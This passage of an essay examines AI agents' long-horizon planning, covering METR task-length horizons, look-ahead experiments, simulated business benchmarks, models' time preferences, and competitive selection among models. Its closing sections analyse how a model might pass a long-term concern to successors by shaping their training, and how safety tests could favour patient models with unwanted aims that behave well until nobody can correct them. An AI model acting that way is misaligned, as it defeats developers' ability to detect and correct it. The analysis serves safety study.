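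Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the strongest models' time horizons are now far above 30 minutes. Their result matters more as a warning that human completion time could also be a poor predictor of difficulty within some range of tasks that take weeks. METR would need many tasks of that length to detect this.

### Why a week-long task may need little foresight

The task-length horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also excludes long tasks that split easily into separate pieces. For example, it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

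METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The agent needs a good memory and the ability to recover from mistakes, but little foresight, because it can deal with one problem at a time. Designing a database does require foresight, because a poor choice in the first hour may be very hard to undo by the end of the week. Yet the two tasks could take a human the same amount of time.

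The pattern of failures also suggests that length is not the main obstacle. If an agent failed only through random slips, which become more likely as a task goes on, it would succeed in about half its attempts at every task close to its horizon. METR normally runs each task six times, and the chance of six identical results on such a task would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Random slips would have produced only about a twentieth as many tasks with the same result every time. Many of the tasks seem to have required something GPT-5 could not do.

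These data also don't show where in a long task agents go wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that how failure builds up within a task can be inferred from success rates at the end of tasks only if the agent gets through the first hour of an eight-hour task as reliably as it completes a one-hour task. This assumption failed in a controlled test with two open models. The test used simple tasks rather than the kind that agents do with tools, so the result may not carry over to METR's tasks. But it is a good reason not to infer from a longer horizon that an agent has become better at avoiding early mistakes.

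### Work that is slow or difficult to judge

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

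Newsroom America gives a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the improvement in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or confirm it quickly, as in choosing a research direction. Organisations have the same difficulty with fifty-year plans because they see so few results to learn from.

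Models also do less well on ordinary office work than METR's original tasks would suggest. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledged this in *Research acceleration* (2026) for the tasks its own employees assign. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

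The writer and investor Ramez Naam claims the largest gap. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these figures with estimates based on METR's data, which are 33 and 41 times as long, or nearly nine hours and about six hours. METR did not measure those longer horizons, which are extrapolated from the models' scores on other tests.

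Impossible tasks could also account for some of the gap, an objection Naam himself discusses. In the earlier example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeded on 80% of tasks that take people about eight hours. Suppose that 15% of its tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To reach 80% overall, it must complete 94% of the rest, which it can do only when they take people about 1.6 hours or less. If 20% are impossible, it never reaches 80%, even on the shortest tasks. So a modest share of requests that lack vital information could make an agent's horizon look very short.

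Such requests are common in real jobs. An employee can often fill in what a colleague forgot to mention, because both have worked on the project for years. METR tries to make its tasks self-contained so that they don't depend on this shared knowledge, and suggests comparing its two-hour tasks with two hours' work by a newcomer. An agent that does badly on office work may therefore lack background knowledge rather than foresight.

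### Greedy choices and early traps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested foresight more directly by removing most other difficulties. They gave a language model questions that it could answer by following links through a network of facts, which always contained a correct path. For example, if a question asks for the capital of the country where a novelist was born, the path might run from the novelist to the village where she was born, then to the country and its capital. A link from the novelist to the foreign capital where she now lives would look more promising at first but lead to the wrong answer.

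The experiment compared three ways of choosing links, all using LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A greedy method took the best-scoring link at each step. Beam search extended this by keeping several of the best-scoring partial paths. The look-ahead method simulated where each link might lead and used the results to choose the next one.

The greedy method became much less accurate as questions required more links, and beam search helped only a little. Look-ahead also lost accuracy, but more slowly. Wang and colleagues then looked at traps, which are first links that scored well but led to poor parts of the network. The greedy method and beam search often took these links, while look-ahead usually avoided them.

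The first choice explained most of the difference. When the researchers forced the model to start with a correct link, all three methods did equally well, and when they forced it into a trap, all three failed. If the difference had come from errors accumulating gradually, one correct link at the start would have helped only a little. Look-ahead often recovered from other mistakes, but the greedy methods rarely did.

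Wang and colleagues also prove that there is no limit to how much a greedy agent can lose, just as when a penalty falls beyond an agent's planning horizon. Keeping more paths does not solve the problem, because a search that keeps ten can drop the right one at the first step if ten dead ends look better at first. In some such worlds, looking one step ahead is enough to find the reward.

The proof shows that choosing the highest-scoring action at each step is dangerous when scores ignore later consequences, but scores can take those consequences into account. A chess player who knew the true chance of winning after each possible move could play perfectly by always choosing the move with the highest chance. Training a model on the results of whole tasks pushes its scores toward reflecting later consequences. Wang and colleagues answer that such a model has done its planning during training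 and cannot revise an early commitment while it acts. That objection is weaker for agents that write out alternatives, test them and go back when one fails.

They also built a planning method called FLARE, which simulates possible futures, uses the outcomes to judge early actions, and plans again after each step. With FLARE, the small LLaMA model often did better than GPT-4o reasoning step by step. Explicit look-ahead clearly helped in both the experiments and the proofs, but the agent had an accurate map on which to simulate its choices. An agent working in an office has to predict how colleagues and customers will respond, and errors in those predictions limit how far ahead it can usefully look. The experiments also used models much weaker than today's, so they show one way agents can fail, but not how often current agents fail that way.

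### Simulated businesses

Running a business tests whether an agent can act sensibly over many decisions. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on buying equipment within a budget, assigning workers to tasks and setting prices. Each simulation lasted 100 periods, and the agent learned the result of one decision before making the next. Every period took place in a new chat session, so an agent had to keep notes to remember its plans. Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, newer ones generally scored higher on all three jobs.

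In these businesses, an agent can earn more by giving up some early profit to gain information. Suppose that trying an unusual price costs $10 and has a one in four chance of revealing a price that earns an extra $2 in every later period. In the first of 100 periods, the expected gain is 0.25 × 2 × 99, or $49.50, well above the $10 cost. An agent that counts only the next ten periods expects to gain $5, which is less than the cost, so it never tries the unusual price.

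Fish and colleagues report that early models explored too little. A short horizon would cause this, but so would overconfidence, because an agent that thinks it already knows the best price has no reason to try another.

*Vending-Bench*, another simulation, has an agent run a vending machine and scores the agent on profit. It is closer to a real business but harder to interpret, because its score has no upper limit. If an agent earns $1,000, nobody can tell whether perfect foresight would have earned $1,100 or $10,000. Fish and colleagues made their pricing simulation simple enough to calculate the best price in every period, so they can measure how far an agent falls short. Neither score separates planning from other skills, since a good memory and better guesses about customers would also raise profits.

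### Whether models prefer sooner rewards

An agent that manages a long task well may still be indifferent to the distant future. To measure patience, Fish and colleagues tested how models trade off sooner rewards against later ones. They also checked whether each model's choices were consistent and whether it could do the same kind of task with only one clear objective. Nearly all recent models did well on both checks. Changing the wording in 36 ways had little effect on their measured patience, so the answers are not just noise.

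It is less clear that these choices reveal a preference. The model won't receive either payment, and it has no living expenses or retirement to plan for. It may answer as a financial adviser would, by comparing the extra money for waiting with the interest a bank would pay. It may also repeat the choices that people typically describe in its training text, and those copied answers could be as stable across 36 wordings as a real preference.

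The shape of a model's discounting might help tell these explanations apart. Fish and colleagues mention earlier work by Mazeika and others suggesting that models may discount hyperbolically, as people do. An animal might do this because it doesn't know how likely it is to lose a reward, but a model loses nothing when an imaginary payment fails to arrive. Hyperbolic answers would therefore be some evidence of copying, though not conclusive evidence, because a model that gives advice might reasonably allow for the chance that someone breaks a promise to pay.

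Studies of risk show that models' choices can differ from people's. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' choices were consistent, for example whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were more consistent than those that did not. One of them, Qwen3-4B, mostly chose whichever gamble had the higher average payoff and showed little sign of loss aversion, the common human tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

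A short instruction could still greatly change these choices. When Tak and colleagues told models to feel mild fear, the models never gambled, even when the odds were good. The 36 wordings in the patience test differed only slightly, so they do not show how a model would respond to a new role. The same model might well answer impatiently as a gambler in debt and patiently as the trustee of an old university, in which case its measured discount rate would depend largely on the role.

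A stronger test would make the agent give something up to write notes. Researchers could limit how much computation it may use and see whether it uses some to write notes that would help only a later user. They could then tell it that someone will delete the notes when its task ends. If it stopped writing them, its choice would depend on the later benefit. If it kept writing them, it would probably just have a habit of taking notes.

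### What competition between developers rewards

AI models meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. They differ from one another, developers keep the methods that score and sell well, and each new model resembles earlier ones because developers reuse data, code and sometimes the trained network itself. Customers will pay for agents that finish longer tasks, so competition strongly rewards this ability. The task-length horizon can grow tenfold in a year, while selection among people takes centuries. Much of this speed comes from engineers improving models deliberately instead of waiting for lucky variants.

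The same competition gives developers little reason to produce models that care about the distant future. If a customer wants an agent to manage a pension for forty years, the customer sets the long-term goal and the agent only needs to be able to plan for it. Training can also reward patience within a task but not beyond it. A model rewarded at the end of a week-long task benefits from giving up some progress on Monday for a better result on Friday, but not from considering the following week. Wei Dai has observed that AI acquired human-like skill without matching long-range competence, as we should expect when feedback comes quickly.

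Quick feedback also favours simpler solutions. If a model can earn full reward by reacting to whatever the grader checks, considering the next ten years adds computation but no reward. Hanna and Ameisen suspect something similar happens in language models, which seem to learn planning only after exhausting easier methods.

Developers also replace their models too quickly to learn from long-term results. Between 4 February and 10 April 2026, METR added measurements of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Even if a developer released a new model only every three months, it would have released twenty more by the time it saw the results of a five-year plan.

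Simulation can avoid this delay, an option that human organisations mostly lack. A computer can simulate months of a vending machine business many times over, and training can reward the agents that finish with the most money. The agents learn what works in the simulation, though, so it has to be close enough to reality. A simulated vending machine business may be, but nobody has a simulator that can predict how a government's pension reform will turn out in fifty years. Simulated training should therefore lengthen planning horizons first in games, engineering and simple businesses, where the rules are known.

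A concern for the distant future might spread among AI models even if developers never selected for it. A model that had this concern and helped to train its successor would want to pass it on so that the successor could continue its plans, while a model that cared only about its current task would have no such reason to influence its successor. This could remove the copying problem that Christiano thinks has held back patience in people. If the concern gained 10% on its rivals with each generation, it would spread from 1% of models to half in 48 generations, or 12 years with a new generation every three months.

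Developers could stop the concern from spreading by training it out of models. If too many models lost it in each generation, it would die out despite its advantage, as a long view does when people lapse from it too often. For the concern to spread, models would also need real influence over how developers train the next generation, which they may gain as they do more AI research. Nobody has measured how fast such a concern would spread or how often models would lose it.

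Selection could act on values as well as patience. Christiano expects competition to favour patient agents and have little effect on what they ultimately want. AI developers, however, try to select for values when they test models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. Among models with values the developers don't want, these tests may favour the patient ones, because an impatient model would act on its aims as soon as it could and be noticed, while a patient one could behave well until nobody could correct it.

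Suppose 100 candidate models have unwanted aims, of which 90 are impatient and 10 are patient. If tests catch 95% of the impatient models and 10% of the patient ones, 4.5 impatient and 9 patient models will remain on average. The tests remove most of the dangerous models but raise the patient share from a tenth to two-thirds. Tests that examine a model's internal computation could reduce this effect if they detected hidden aims directly.

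The example assumes that some models already have aims that extend beyond their current task. Training does little to encourage such aims if every reward arrives within a week. Rewarding agents for results months later may make them more likely, even if developers only want an agent that can finish longer jobs.
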